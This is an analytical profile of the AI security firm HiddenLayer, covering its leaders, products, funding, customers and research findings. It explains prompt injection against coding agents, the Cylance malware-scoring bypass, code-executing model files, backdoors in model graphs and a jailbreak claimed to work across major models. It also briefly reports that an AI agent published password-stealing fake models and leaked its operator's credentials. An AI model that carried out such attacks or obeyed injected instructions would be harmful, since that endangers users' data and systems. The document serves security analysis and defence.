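# HiddenLayer: the founders, leaders, products and public positions of an AI security company

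## Who founded HiddenLayer, and who runs it now?

HiddenLayer is a company in Austin, Texas, that sells software to protect AI systems from attack. Chris Sestito, Tanner Burns and James (Jim) Ballard founded it in 2022, and Sestito still runs it as chief executive. Businesses and government agencies use the software to list the AI they have, check models for tampering, test them with simulated attacks and monitor them in use, according to AI Engineer's *HiddenLayer*, a profile on a conference organiser's website. Investors had put about $156 million into the company by September 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *As AI security concerns rise, HiddenLayer raises $100M and Huskeys bags $27M* (2026).

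The company works in adversarial machine learning, the study of attacks that make a machine-learning model fail, leak information or misbehave, and of defences against them. A model learns its rule for sorting things from examples, and the rule usually has gaps that its makers don't know about. In what HiddenLayer calls an "inference attack", an attacker studies a model's responses to learn how it decides, in order to create inputs that fool it. For example, a fraudster might send many small payments through a bank's fraud filter, note which ones are accepted, and make the next payment resemble them.

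Three more terms come up constantly in the company's work. A model file is the saved form of a trained model. In some formats it can run code when someone opens it, so a model downloaded from the internet can carry malware. Prompt injection is text that causes a language model, the kind of model behind a chatbot, to follow an attacker's instructions instead of those of its operator or user. The text might be in an email the user has asked the model to summarise. An AI agent is a model connected to tools so it can take actions such as running commands or editing files. Prompt injection is more dangerous with an agent because it can make the agent delete a file, not just give a bad answer.

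### The attack on Cylance

The founders trace their company to an event in 2019 at Cylance, an antivirus maker that by then belonged to BlackBerry. Traditional antivirus software compares files with the signatures of known malware. Cylance instead trained a neural network on good and bad files to classify files nobody had seen before.

On 18 July 2019 two researchers at a Sydney security firm showed how to fool Cylance's malware detector. Skylight Cyber's *Cylance, I Kill You!* (2019) explains that the product turned each file into about 7,000 measurements and combined them into a score from −1000 (most malicious) to +1000 (most harmless). Many of the measurements depended only on which pieces of text the file contained. Cylance also kept a short list of exceptions that could overrule the score for particular families of programs. The researchers suspected that Cylance had added these after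 the model misclassified the programs. One exception was for a popular online game, and they guessed that later retraining had left the model itself biased towards the game's text. When they added some of that text to a lightly altered copy of Mimikatz, a well-known hacking tool, its score rose from −852 to +999, and the tool still ran. The same method worked on all of the top 10 malware programs of May 2019 and on close to 90% of a larger sample of 384.

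Cylance answered within three days and admitted a vulnerability, but objected to Skylight's phrase "universal bypass". It said the flaw let someone manipulate one type of feature, which misled the model only "in limited circumstances", according to SearchSecurity's *Researchers fool Cylance AI antimalware with 'simple' bypass*. *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019), a notice from Carnegie Mellon University's CERT Coordination Center, which tracks software flaws, puts the reported success rate at about 85% and the rate in Cylance's own tests at 50%. Neither side's wording fits these rates very well, since the method failed on some files but still worked half the time in the vendor's own tests.

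According to the CERT Coordination Center, Cylance learned of the problem on 18 July, the day Skylight published, and began sending customers an automatic patch on 21 July. Skylight had not warned Cylance beforehand. One of Skylight's researchers, Adi Ashkenazy, told SearchSecurity that they saw the trick as a "passive bypass" rather than a software vulnerability. Critics didn't accept this, and Loeb (2019), in *Skylight Says Cylance Can Be Bypassed; Cylance Says, 'Not So Fast, There!'*, called the disclosure completely irresponsible.

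Cylance said that the patch had fully fixed the flaw. The CERT Coordination Center expected the patch to stop the particular text that Skylight Cyber had used, but thought that the model's remaining features "almost certainly provide adequate freedom for tampering". In September Skylight wrote that the trick still worked on the home edition, and that it had been unable to check the business edition.

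### How HiddenLayer tells it

HiddenLayer's account on its company page is more alarming, and a reader who knew only that page would probably picture a criminal campaign. The company writes that "attackers" had exploited Cylance's model with an inference attack, which let them produce files that could evade detection and "infect every Cylance customer".

It appears to be the same event. In February 2024 the company wrote to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, about AI security. The letter, HiddenLayer (2024), repeats the story of "the attackers" and links to a blog post that describes the attack in detail. That post is Skylight's, so according to the company's own reference, the attackers were two researchers who published their findings.

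Neither Skylight, the CERT Coordination Center, HiddenLayer nor the press coverage reports a case of criminals using the method. CERT warned only that even unsophisticated attackers could exploit the flaw. Skylight also withheld the name of the game until September, so anyone who wanted to copy the trick in July would have had to find the right text themselves. Criminals may still have used it, but "infect every Cylance customer" describes a possible attack rather than a reported one. It also overstates what was possible, since the product still caught some of the altered malware.

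The label "inference attack" is also a loose fit, because studying the scoring engine's responses was only part of Skylight's work. Its researchers fed files to the engine and watched the scores change, but much of what they learned came from taking apart the product's code and the model data that Cylance shipped with it.

In a 2023 interview on Sales Bluebird, a podcast about selling cybersecurity products, Sestito said that he and his co-founders led Cylance's response. He said that once the repaired model was back in service, they concluded that everyone who put machine learning into products would face the same problem. Their leading role is plausible given the jobs they held, but it rests on their word, because the CERT notice and the 2019 press coverage don't name the people who did the repair. Their conclusion about machine learning has better support. The CERT Coordination Center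 also treated the flaw as one instance of a common weakness in machine learning, and expected Skylight's method to work against other security products that use the technology.

By February 2026 the company was also using a different origin story. HiddenLayer's *About us* describes the founders as researchers who "uncovered the first-ever AI-specific malware". This seems unlikely to refer to the Cylance episode, in which the AI was the target and the malware was ordinary. The page doesn't identify the AI-specific malware, and the company's longer accounts of its founding don't mention it.

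### The three founders

Sestito, who goes by Tito, began as a malware analyst at the food distributor US Foods and moved to Cylance in the same role. He spent about five years there, including a year and a half after BlackBerry took it over. His exact job in 2019 is a little unclear. According to the company page, he led threat research. In the Sales Bluebird interview, he said he was vice president of research and intelligence at the time, though he had earlier agreed with the host that he finished at Cylance as a director of threat research.

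Burns and Ballard worked with Sestito at Cylance, and the three then moved "as a pack", as he put it, to Agari, an email security company, and Qualys, which sells security software to businesses. All three were technical, and none had sold software for a living. Sestito joked in 2023 that Burns and Ballard worked at an adversarial machine learning company while he worked at a sales and marketing one. HiddenLayer says it was founded in March 2022 and launched publicly that July.

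Sestito is chairman of the board and chief executive, according to his HiddenLayer biography. HiddenLayer's company page still listed both titles in June 2026, and its newsroom still listed him as chief executive in late November.

Burns is chief scientist and the least documented of the three. The company describes him on its page as a machine learning engineer, automation specialist and published researcher. The account of his work at the earlier firms comes from Sestito's interview.

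According to HiddenLayer's biography of Ballard, at Cylance he took malware apart to see how it worked, defined categories of threat and worked with the data scientists behind the antivirus product. At Agari he worked on detecting business email compromise, in which a fraudster poses as a colleague or supplier. At Qualys he worked on software that watches computers for signs of an intruder. His title is now CIO, which normally stands for chief information officer. The company page listed that title in January 2026, as did The Org's *HiddenLayer*, a third-party organisation chart, in February. AI Engineer also listed it in late August, but that profile draws mainly on HiddenLayer's own pages, so it adds little independent confirmation. According to the biography, Ballard also oversees the research team, which is unusual for a CIO. This may be out of date, since the team's current page doesn't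 list him.

### The other executives

Several of the senior people around the founders came from the same few employers. HiddenLayer (2023) announced the appointment of Malcolm Harkins as chief security and trust officer on 17 October 2023. He had previously worked at Cylance and Intel and testified before a US Senate committee. He handles much of the company's communication with government and signed its letter to NIST. He still held the post on 10 March 2026, when HiddenLayer (2026) reported his induction into a hall of fame for security executives.

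Jacob Rideout, the chief technology officer, came from Salesforce and Agari, according to HiddenLayer's biography of him. His start date is less clear. The Org's *Jacob Rideout* lists him as chief technology officer and founding adviser since June 2022, but also lists him at Salesforce until May 2023. Perhaps he advised the company first and joined full time later. The company page listed him in January 2026, as did The Org's chart in February.

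It is unclear whether Mike Bruchanski is still chief product officer. HiddenLayer (2024) named him to the job on 27 August 2024. The company page did not include him in its list of leaders in January 2026, but The Org still listed him in the post a month later. Third-party directories and companies' own websites are both often out of date.

Research has changed too. In January 2026 the company page listed Tom Bonner as vice president of research. Bonner is another Cylance and BlackBerry veteran, and The Org's *Tom Bonner* still showed him at HiddenLayer in May. By September he was missing from the team listed on HiddenLayer's *Advancing the Science of AI Security*, which names no overall head of research. It lists three directors:

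- Jason Martin, for adversarial research
- Kasimir Schulz, for security research
- Eoin Wickens, for threat intelligence

Andrew Davis is listed with them as chief data scientist, the title he already had in January. Schulz seems to have been promoted during the year, since the company page had listed him as a principal researcher. It is unclear whether Bonner has left the company or is just no longer listed on the page.

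Turnover is easiest to see in sales, where HiddenLayer has announced three chief revenue officers in four years. HiddenLayer (2022) introduced Abigail Maines, from the security company Cybereason, on 20 September 2022, two months after the public launch. Chelsea Strong, who had held early sales jobs at the security firms CrowdStrike and FireEye before they went public, followed on 16 July 2025. HiddenLayer (2025) put her in charge of global sales and customer success. On 12 August 2026, HiddenLayer (2026) named Mike Gesnaldo, who had worked at CrowdStrike, Tanium and Dazz. His announcement doesn't mention Strong, and it's unclear when or why she left the post, or when Maines left. A change of sales chief after a year can mean missed targets, a company that has outgrown its first hires, or nothing much. HiddenLayer reported fast growth over the same period, which is some evidence against missed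 targets.

HiddenLayer said in September that more hires were coming, but in late November its newsroom still listed no senior appointment after Gesnaldo's.

### The board

In January 2026 the company page listed five directors. Sestito chaired the board. Three of the others came from investors: Todd Graham from M12, Microsoft's venture fund; Alan Freedman from Moore Strategic Ventures; and Mark Hatfield from Ten Eleven Ventures. The fifth was Josh Lemos, chief information security officer at the software company GitLab. The page listed advisers separately, including Matt Wolff, formerly Cylance's chief data scientist.

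That list predates the company's largest funding round, a $100 million investment led by Delta-v Capital in September 2026. Lead investors often take a board seat, but HiddenLayer (2026) announced the round without mentioning any change to the board. The announcement quoted Hatfield and Dan Williams, a Delta-v partner, but called neither a director.

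## What does HiddenLayer sell, and who pays for it?

HiddenLayer sells one platform with four parts: AI Discovery, AI Supply Chain Security, AI Attack Simulation and AI Runtime Security. It added AI Discovery in December 2025. The other three are older products that it renamed that month from Model Scanner, Automated Red Teaming for AI, and AI Detection and Response, according to *Introducing Workflow-Aligned Modules in the HiddenLayer AI Security Platform* (Abdulhayoglu, 2025). HiddenLayer doesn't publish prices and gives quotes on request, according to Gartner, a research firm that collects reviews of business software.

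### Finding models and scanning them

Employees often download models, connect software to outside AI services or set up agents without telling their security team. HiddenLayer's discovery module searches Amazon's, Microsoft's and Google's clouds, and a customer's own virtual machines and software, for AI that nobody has registered. The company's *Discover Every Model, Agent, and AI Workflow* describes an inventory that records each model's origin and licence, with labels such as "critical" or "third-party". The problem is probably common, though its size is hard to judge. In *Securing the AI Supply Chain* (2026), a Palo Alto Networks podcast episode, the firm's head of AI security, Ian Swanson, said that security chiefs usually guess they have 100 to 150 models in use when the real number is in the tens of thousands. Swanson sells a competing product, and the number depends heavily on what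 counts as a model.

Model scanning means checking a model file for malicious code, tampering or known flaws before anyone uses it. The main danger comes from pickle, a Python file format. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the model in memory, and these can call ordinary Python functions. The computer carries out the instructions when it loads the file, so a command added by an attacker runs before anyone asks the model a question. Many files made with PyTorch, a popular tool for building models, carry this risk, according to Spectra Assure's *ML model scan*, the documentation for another scanner. Newer formats such as Safetensors store the model's data and don't support code that runs on loading. But pickle remains common, as the security firm Trail of Bits complained in *Fickling's new AI/ML pickle file scanner* (2025).

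A scanner avoids the danger by reading the instructions without carrying them out. It lists the functions that the instructions would call and looks for any that could run commands, contact the internet or read private files. Harmless models use some of the same functions, so finding one doesn't prove that a model is malicious. HiddenLayer's *Model Scanner Detection Categories and Severity Levels* ranks code that runs on loading as critical and unexpected network requests as high. It ranks malware stored among the model's numbers as low, presumably because another program would have to extract and run it.

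HiddenLayer's scanner also examines the model's internal layers for tampering and records a known-good version so that later changes can be detected. A HiddenLayer datasheet also lists "dynamic analysis" as a method, which normally means running a file in isolation and watching what it does, so the scanner may run files as well as read them.

Any list of dangerous functions needs constant updating. In April 2025 HiddenLayer added to its list functions from three Python libraries that attackers could use to run malicious code, according to its *Model Scanner Release Notes*. Fickling, the free scanner from Trail of Bits, can instead allow only functions from a safe list. That stops attacks nobody has seen before, but it can also block a harmless model that uses an unlisted function.

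### Simulated attacks

The attack simulation module automates red teaming, in which a company attacks its own system to find weaknesses before release. HiddenLayer (2025) announced an enhanced version on 1 December 2025 but gave little detail about the attacks. Swanson's description of the equivalent at Palo Alto Networks gives some idea of how such tools work. That software runs a library of known attacks against an application and produces a scorecard, which the customer uses to decide whether to launch and what to block afterwards. A good score shows only that the application withstood the attacks in the library.

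### Runtime security

HiddenLayer's first product, launched in July 2022, monitored models in use to catch inference attacks like the one on the bank's fraud filter. The software converted a model's inputs and outputs into numbers without context and looked for suspicious patterns. HiddenLayer (2022) stressed that the software needed no access to the model or the customer's raw data, which many companies guard closely. By September 2023, the platform could also alert administrators and isolate a compromised model, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI cybersecurity startup HiddenLayer raises $50M* (2023).

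As customers adopted chatbots, the company extended AI Detection and Response to language models. According to a HiddenLayer datasheet, the product also covers prompt injection and leaks of personal data.

Agent Harness Security, released on 3 August 2026, covers AI agents that write code. A harness is the software that connects a model to files, tools and memory. Some harnesses have hooks, which are points where outside software can inspect, and sometimes change, what the agent is about to read or do. Suppose a developer asks an agent to fix a bug, and a text file in the project contains an instruction to send the company's passwords elsewhere. HiddenLayer's software can remove the passwords from the text before the model reads it, add a correction that steers the agent away from the malicious text, or block the command that would send the data. According to HiddenLayer, the first two responses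 let the agent keep working, but a block can halt a long automated job until a developer steps in.

The software also analyses the whole session, because reading the file and running the command might each look harmless alone. Purewal (2026) acknowledges in *Agent Harness Security* that all this depends on the hooks. HiddenLayer can redact or block only where the coding agent's platform allows it, and elsewhere it may only be able to record what happened. The product shows customers which controls are active, but neither Purewal nor the launch announcement names the supported agents, so buyers can't tell from either source how much protection to expect.

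The original promise about privacy also doesn't fit this product well, because software has to read a password to remove it from a prompt.

Prempti, a free alternative, also applies security policies to a coding agent's use of tools. The team behind the open-source security tool Falco introduced it on 12 May 2026, nearly three months before HiddenLayer's launch. CNCF's *Introducing Prempti* (2026) describes it as experimental, so a large company might still prefer to pay for a supported product.

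### How many alarms are real?

When attacks are rare, most of the alarms from this kind of detector can be false. For example, if a company's chatbot receives 1,000,000 prompts, of which 1,000 are attacks, a detector that catches 95% of the attacks and wrongly flags 1% of the 999,000 harmless prompts would raise 950 real alarms and 9,990 false ones. Only about 9% of its alarms would be real.

Even if the product caught every attack, only about 9% of flagged prompts would be attacks. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% would raise that share to about 49%. If the company blocks flagged prompts automatically, a 1% false-alarm rate means refusing almost 10,000 legitimate requests.

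Real detectors can do much worse than the invented one. *PromptShield* (2025) tested PromptGuard, a popular free detector, and found that it caught 22.8% of attacks and wrongly flagged about 3% of harmless use at one setting. The researchers doubted that any model provider would want to deploy it. HiddenLayer's launch announcements and its datasheet for AI Detection and Response give neither a catch rate nor a false-alarm rate.

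### Has anyone tested the products independently?

No independent test of HiddenLayer's products appears to be public. Researchers have tested other companies' scanners, especially free ones. *DITTO* (2026) assembled 1,051 pickle-based models, 92 of them malicious, and compared a new scanner with ModelScan, PickleScan and Fickling. *Detecting AI Pickling* planted malicious code in model files and tried four ways of reading them. Neither paper tested HiddenLayer's scanner.

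A vendor's own results would be a weak substitute, because a detector can score well on attacks it saw in training. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) checked for this possibility by searching two detectors' training data for material from the tests.

Other recognition doesn't fill the gap. HiddenLayer won a start-up contest at the RSA Conference, a large security event, in 2023. Care (2025) mentions the win in *Generative AI Defense*, a market report from the analyst firm KuppingerCole, and calls the company a possible "serious contender". But Care rated nine other vendors and put HiddenLayer on a separate list of companies to watch. On Gartner's site, the company averaged 4.0 out of 5 from just three user reviews in one category. In March 2026, one reviewer praised fast deployment, while another complained that deployment takes significant engineering.

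### The investors

HiddenLayer raised its roughly $156 million in three rounds.

| Date | Amount | Lead investors | Other named investors |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2022 | $6 million | Ten Eleven Ventures | None |
| September 2023 | $50 million | M12, Moore Strategic Ventures | Ten Eleven Ventures, Booz Allen Ventures, IBM Ventures, Capital One Ventures |
| September 2026 | $100 million | Delta-v Capital | Ten Eleven Ventures, Morgan Stanley, M12, Booz Allen Ventures |

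The law firm Shearman & Sterling, which advised on the 2023 round, confirmed its size and investors in *HiddenLayer Raises $50 Million Series A Financing* (2023). HiddenLayer did not disclose a valuation with the 2026 round, and none appears to be public.

Several of the backers are strategic investors, meaning they have business interests in the field as well as hoping for a return. Microsoft owns M12, Booz Allen is a large government contractor, and Capital One and Morgan Stanley are banks, the sort of company that buys HiddenLayer's software. Microsoft and IBM also compete with HiddenLayer, and both have products among the nine that Care rated.

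### Does the growth claim hold up?

HiddenLayer said in September 2026 that its annual recurring revenue, the yearly value of its current subscriptions, had grown more than tenfold in a year. Sestito told TechCrunch that this revenue was now in the tens of millions of dollars, according to SiliconANGLE. Taken literally, the two claims together mean it was less than $100 million now and less than $10 million a year earlier. The company hasn't published either figure.

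The best outside check is an undated article in The Information, a technology news site. Citing a person who had spoken with company executives, it reported that HiddenLayer had passed $5 million in annualised revenue "by last fall". The company had told potential investors that it aimed to reach $10 million by the end of 2024 and $30 million a year later. The article describes HiddenLayer as three years old, which suggests that it was published in 2025 and that the $5 million figure refers to autumn 2024. It could also be from 2024, since a company would more naturally set a target for that year before the year was nearly over.

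On either date, HiddenLayer probably missed at least the first target. If it had less than $10 million in September 2025, it either had not reached the pace it wanted for the end of 2024 or had reached it and then fallen below it. To hit the second target, it would have had to more than triple in about four months. That is possible for a company that grew tenfold in a year, but it would mean most of the year's growth factor came early.

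The figures are hard to reconcile unless revenue is now quite high. If revenue never fell below $5 million, tenfold growth puts it above $50 million today. If it is now closer to $20 million, it was under $2 million a year ago, well below what The Information had reported.

However, the two figures may not measure the same thing. Annualised revenue is usually a recent month's or quarter's revenue scaled up to a year, and it can include consulting and other one-off work that annual recurring revenue leaves out. HiddenLayer sells professional services, and a company moving from consulting to subscriptions could report tenfold growth in recurring revenue while its total sales grew much more slowly. The claim of tenfold growth may well be true, but its significance is hard to judge without the starting figure.

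More than 90% of the growth came from customers added in the past year, according to *AI安全市场爆发式增长 HiddenLayer获1亿美元融资* (2026), a report on the Chinese financial news site CFi.CN. This suggests real demand, but also that much of the revenue is too new to have come up for renewal. The report cites Gartner's forecast that companies will spend $2.83 billion on AI security tools in 2026, up 83% from 2025. Even with revenue of just under $100 million, HiddenLayer would have less than 4% of that market.

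### The customers

HiddenLayer says it signed more than 50 new platform customers in the year to September 2026. It describes them mostly by industry, including banking, insurance, airlines, pharmaceuticals and the US defence and intelligence communities. Financial services and large technology companies are its two biggest sectors, according to CFi.CN.

One customer develops leading AI models and has more than 700 million weekly users. HiddenLayer did not name the developer, and wrote only that it "supports" the developer in securing those users. It's unclear how many of the users' conversations pass through HiddenLayer's software, and the company has not disclosed what the developer pays. A single contract of this kind could account for a large share of HiddenLayer's revenue, which would make its growth more fragile than one would expect with 50 customers.

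HiddenLayer has few publicly named customers. Two executives at Zivian Health, a healthcare company, endorsed Agent Harness Security at its launch, but they described what they wanted from such a tool and gave no results. HiddenLayer's website also carries praise from the security chiefs of the National Football League and GitLab, but doesn't identify either organisation as a customer. GitLab's security chief, Josh Lemos, sat on HiddenLayer's board in January 2026, so his praise isn't independent.

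The company also announced several partnerships in 2026, which are better evidence of sales channels than of actual sales. It joined a Databricks programme for companies that run AI on Databricks' data platform, and agreed with the AI developer Cohere to protect agents on Cohere's North platform. HiddenLayer also deployed North for its own employees. It was a founding member of a ServiceNow alliance, alongside OpenAI, Anthropic and competitors such as Cisco.

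### Government work

HiddenLayer's government announcements involve large sums, but little of that money clearly goes to the company. On 2 June 2026 it became "awardable" in the Pentagon's Tradewinds marketplace, a library of pitch videos that officials have already assessed. This makes it easier for government buyers to choose a product. HiddenLayer (2026) did not report a purchase.

In January 2026 HiddenLayer announced that the Missile Defense Agency had selected it for SHIELD, a framework contract under which the agency can place orders with approved companies. HiddenLayer can compete for these orders but is not guaranteed any. Spending across the whole programme is capped at $151 billion.

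The US Department of Energy selected Prometheus, a project to apply AI to designing, licensing and running nuclear reactors, for $60 million in funding over three years, subject to Congress providing the money. Idaho National Laboratory leads the project, which also includes three other national laboratories, universities and more than 20 companies. HiddenLayer will contribute expertise in securing AI. It didn't disclose its share, but if the companies split the full $60 million equally among themselves, each would get less than $3 million.

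### Competitors and the case for an independent supplier

Many of HiddenLayer's closest rivals now belong to larger companies. Superblocks' *13 Best Generative AI Security Tools I Compared for 2026* (2026), a software company's guide to the market, dates the first of these acquisitions to October 2024, when Cisco bought Robust Intelligence. Palo Alto Networks bought Protect AI in July 2025. SentinelOne, F5 and Check Point made deals for Prompt Security, CalypsoAI and Lakera that August and September. In March 2026 OpenAI agreed to buy Promptfoo, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google Partner Tenex Raises $250 Million for AI Security Tools* (2026).

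Protect AI may be the most direct comparison. Its founder, Swanson, said that Palo Alto Networks took two and a half months to merge Protect AI's products into Prisma AIRS, a platform that now offers discovery, assessment and runtime protection. HiddenLayer sells much the same parts, and Palo Alto Networks can offer them to its existing customers. Promptfoo competes on price with a free model scanner that covers more than 42 file formats, which its engineer Chhabria describes in *Open Sourcing ModelAudit*. CrowdStrike, a much larger security company, sells a product under a name HiddenLayer once used, *AI Detection and Response (AIDR)*.

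A buyer has good reason to choose one of the larger firms if it already has a contract with one, because adding a feature is less work than adding a supplier. Care warned that specialist companies struggle against rivals with existing customers, and that start-ups may have better technology but carry commercial risks. HiddenLayer's new $100 million reduces the risk that it will run out of money.

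The main argument for an independent supplier is that it can protect models and software made by many companies without favouring one. Care considered the risk of lock-in substantial with the platforms of Microsoft, Palo Alto Networks and IBM. A model developer that owns a company that tests models, as OpenAI does with Promptfoo, may also have a conflict of interest. HiddenLayer is less exposed to that conflict but not free of it, since Microsoft's fund is an investor and a leading model developer is a customer. HiddenLayer may also lose its independence, as Protect AI did in July 2025, so a customer who picks it to avoid the big platforms could end up on one anyway.

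## What has its research found?

Outsiders can check HiddenLayer's research more easily than its products. When the company reports a flaw in someone else's software, the software's maintainers can confirm, dispute or fix it.

HiddenLayer's research group is called the Synaptic Adversarial Intelligence team. In the conference talk *Malice in Chains*, Janus, Bonner and Wickens (2024) said the team had more than 60 years of combined experience in fields such as malware analysis and digital forensics. By HiddenLayer's count in September 2026, its researchers hold 39 granted patents and have 65 pending. That shows steady output, but patent offices judge whether ideas are new and don't test whether they stop attacks.

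The company also says it works with several bodies that shape security practice, including NIST; CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency; MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the government; and OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on software risks. In its announcement, HiddenLayer says this work has improved red-teaming methods, but it doesn't name any standard or document that its researchers helped write.

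HiddenLayer can issue CVE numbers, the identifiers the security industry uses to track known flaws. MITRE's *CVE-2024-27322* (2024) records that HiddenLayer issued the number for a flaw its own researchers had found. A CVE number on a HiddenLayer discovery therefore does not show that anyone outside the company has confirmed the flaw.

### Ransomware in a model file

Most of the team's checkable work concerns the AI supply chain, the outside models, datasets, software and hosting services that an organisation uses to build its AI. In *Weaponizing ML Models with Ransomware*, Wickens, Janus and Bonner (December 2022) demonstrated that an attacker could deliver ransomware, which locks a victim's files until they pay, through a machine learning model. The attack relied on model files that run code when opened, so anyone who downloaded ready-made models from public collections was exposed.

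HiddenLayer's *Machine Learning is the New Launchpad for Ransomware* reports that many security products failed to detect the technique, though this claim rests on the company's word. The underlying weakness is not in dispute, and Bonner described running code through models as "low-hanging fruit" in CyberWire's *Research Saturday 2.4.23* (2023), a podcast interview. The demonstration mattered mainly because it alerted people who thought of models as data to the risk. Dark Reading's *Machine Learning Models*, a trade press report, warned that attackers could use a model to enter a company's network and then spread through it.

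The risk was built into the file formats, so no single patch could fix it. Users had to scan the files or move to a safer format.

### Hugging Face's conversion service

Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, created the Safetensors format for this reason. It also ran a service that converted older model files. A bot then offered the safer copy to the model's owner, who could accept or reject it.

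In February 2024, HiddenLayer's *Hijacking Safetensors Conversion on Hugging Face* reported that the service opened the old files in the unsafe way, a serious flaw that could let a malicious model take control of it. An attacker could then have posed as the official bot and proposed changes to any model on the site, or tampered with models as users converted them. The Safetensors format itself was not at fault.

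An attack through the service could have reached many people. The bot had made 42,657 contributions, and both Google and Microsoft had accepted its changes to some of their models. Among the two companies' most popular models, those with changes from the bot had more than 16 million downloads in a month. These figures show how widely people trusted the bot, but they don't measure harm. HiddenLayer reported no tampering, though it publicly asked whether someone had already abused the service.

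Part of the finding was already public. Trail of Bits' *EleutherAI Security Assessment* (2023), a March 2023 audit of the Safetensors software, listed the conversion tool as vulnerable to malicious code. This supports HiddenLayer's diagnosis, but the basic weakness had been known for almost a year. HiddenLayer identified the further consequence of running the tool as a public service with a trusted bot attached.

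HiddenLayer says it contacted Hugging Face before publishing, to give it time to shut down the service or add safeguards. It's unclear whether Hugging Face did either.

### The R language

Of HiddenLayer's findings, the one about R, a programming language popular with statisticians, has the best outside confirmation. Kasimir Schulz and Kieran Evans found that a saved R data file could run hidden code on the computer of the person who opened it. Users don't expect such files to run code, according to *R Programming Language implementations are vulnerable to arbitrary code execution during deserialization* (2024), a notice from CERT/CC, which also assessed the Cylance flaw. The R flaw affected every version from 1.4.0 until 4.4.0.

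R's maintainers told CERT/CC that "the report is correct" and blocked the behaviour in version 4.4.0, released in April 2024. On 1 May, the US government agency CISA warned in *CERT/CC Reports R Programming Language Vulnerability* (2024) that an attacker could take control of an affected system, and encouraged users to update.

R's maintainers, the R Core Team, called the flaw a bug and welcomed HiddenLayer's report as one of many, but wrote "we reject the idea that there are wider security implications" in their *Statement on CVE-2024-27322* (2024). They argued that any full programming language lets people write malicious code, and that users should open only files they trust.

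This is a fair point about R packages, which contain code anyway, so an attacker who can get someone to install one hardly needs the flaw. The point is weaker for data files, because a researcher who would never run a stranger's program might well open a stranger's dataset. Before R 4.4.0, opening the dataset could be just as dangerous.

### Fake models and an unpatched database

By 2026 HiddenLayer was also finding real criminal campaigns. On 7 May it discovered a Hugging Face page that imitated OpenAI's Privacy Filter and copied its description almost word for word. The page had instructions to run a file that, on Windows, installed software to steal passwords, browser sessions and cryptocurrency wallets. Hugging Face confirmed that the page broke its rules and removed it, according to HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026).

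The page reached the top of Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer thought the attackers had almost certainly inflated this number. Of the 667 accounts that had "liked" the page, 657 had names that looked automatically generated and fitted one of two patterns. The number of real victims is unknown. HiddenLayer also found six more pages, under another account, with nearly identical malware.

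This attack was more conventional than the 2022 demonstration. The model was only bait, and the victim had to run a program, as with any fake download.

Later that month HiddenLayer disclosed a flaw in ChromaDB, a free database that AI applications use to search documents by meaning. One version of its server loaded the model specified in a request before checking whether the sender had permission. Tonglet (2026) explained in *ChromaToast Served Pre-Auth* that a stranger could therefore take control of the server and read the passwords and data stored there.

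Tonglet reported that 73% of the ChromaDB servers he found on the open internet ran version 1.0.0 or later, the range that contains the flaw. The share with the flaw is probably lower, because ChromaDB comes with two kinds of server, only the one written in Python has the flaw, and some of the 73% presumably ran the other kind. SecurityWeek's *Unpatched ChromaDB Vulnerability Can Lead to Server Takeover* therefore probably overstates the share by reporting that roughly 73% "are affected".

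HiddenLayer says it first contacted Chroma, the database's developer, on 17 February, and published in May after several more attempts went unanswered. It may not have been the first to find the problem. An independent researcher known as Azraelxuemo told SecurityWeek that they had reported it in November 2025 and also received no reply. Hadrian, another security firm, credits HiddenLayer with a report that November, but this conflicts with HiddenLayer's timeline, and Hadrian may have confused the two reports.

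Hadrian's analysis supports the technical finding and found the flaw still present in version 1.5.9, the release after the last one HiddenLayer had checked. HiddenLayer registered another ChromaDB flaw in June. MITRE's *CVE-2026-45833* (2026) lists every version from 0.4.17 onwards as affected, with no fixed version. HiddenLayer supplied that list in June, so Chroma may have fixed the flaw since. Tonglet advises users to switch to the unaffected server or restrict who can reach the Python one until the May flaw is fixed.

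### How common are malicious models?

Malicious models are a real threat, but recent searches have found few of them. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 27 November 2026) reports that a scan of all 3.27 million public model pages on Hugging Face found five malicious models, downloaded 2,428 times in total. In the title, Düzgün calls these downloads "victims", though someone can download a file without triggering the malware.

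The true total is probably higher than five. The scan's findings concern GGUF, a popular format for running language models on personal computers, and other formats have their own weaknesses. A scan also misses anything Hugging Face has already removed. Three days earlier, the security firm JFrog had caught an AI agent publishing fake models that stole passwords and keys. The same day, Hugging Face disabled all 13 pages involved, and JFrog found no sign of a real victim, according to ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026). The agent had, however, tested the malware on itself and leaked its operator's credentials.

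Security researchers, rather than criminals, may have made some of the models that scanners flag. *Some Models Pose Security Risk*, a summary of reports from 2024, noted that many flagged models seemed to come from a South Korean research network.

HiddenLayer was right in 2022 that attackers could use models to carry malware, and some now do. The public evidence doesn't show that this happens often, but a company that downloads thousands of models still has reason to scan them, since a single malicious file can compromise its systems.

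### Backdoors and a long-lived jailbreak

HiddenLayer also showed in 2024 that an attacker could plant a lasting backdoor, a hidden change that makes a model misbehave when a chosen trigger appears, as SecurityWeek described in *ShadowLogic Attack Targets AI Model Graphs to Create Codeless Backdoors*. In April 2025 it reported that one jailbreak worked on the major models of the time, according to SecurityWeek's *All Major Gen-AI Models Vulnerable to ‘Policy Puppetry’ Prompt Injection Attack*. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce what its developer trained it to refuse.

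HiddenLayer made a much stronger claim in autumn 2026, when it promoted a podcast interview with Sestito covering why a jailbreak it published "two years ago still works on every major model". The company didn't name the jailbreak in the promotion. The April 2025 one is the most likely candidate, since the company presented it as universal, but it was only about a year and a half old.

The promotion also includes no evidence, such as a list of models, test dates or success rates. HiddenLayer ran the original tests itself, on models from eight developers, and had to adjust the attack slightly for some models. Tangermann, writing for the news site Futurism, named Google's Gemini 2.5, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 and OpenAI's GPT-4o among the targets. The developers have since replaced all three, so the 2025 results can't show that the jailbreak works on today's models.

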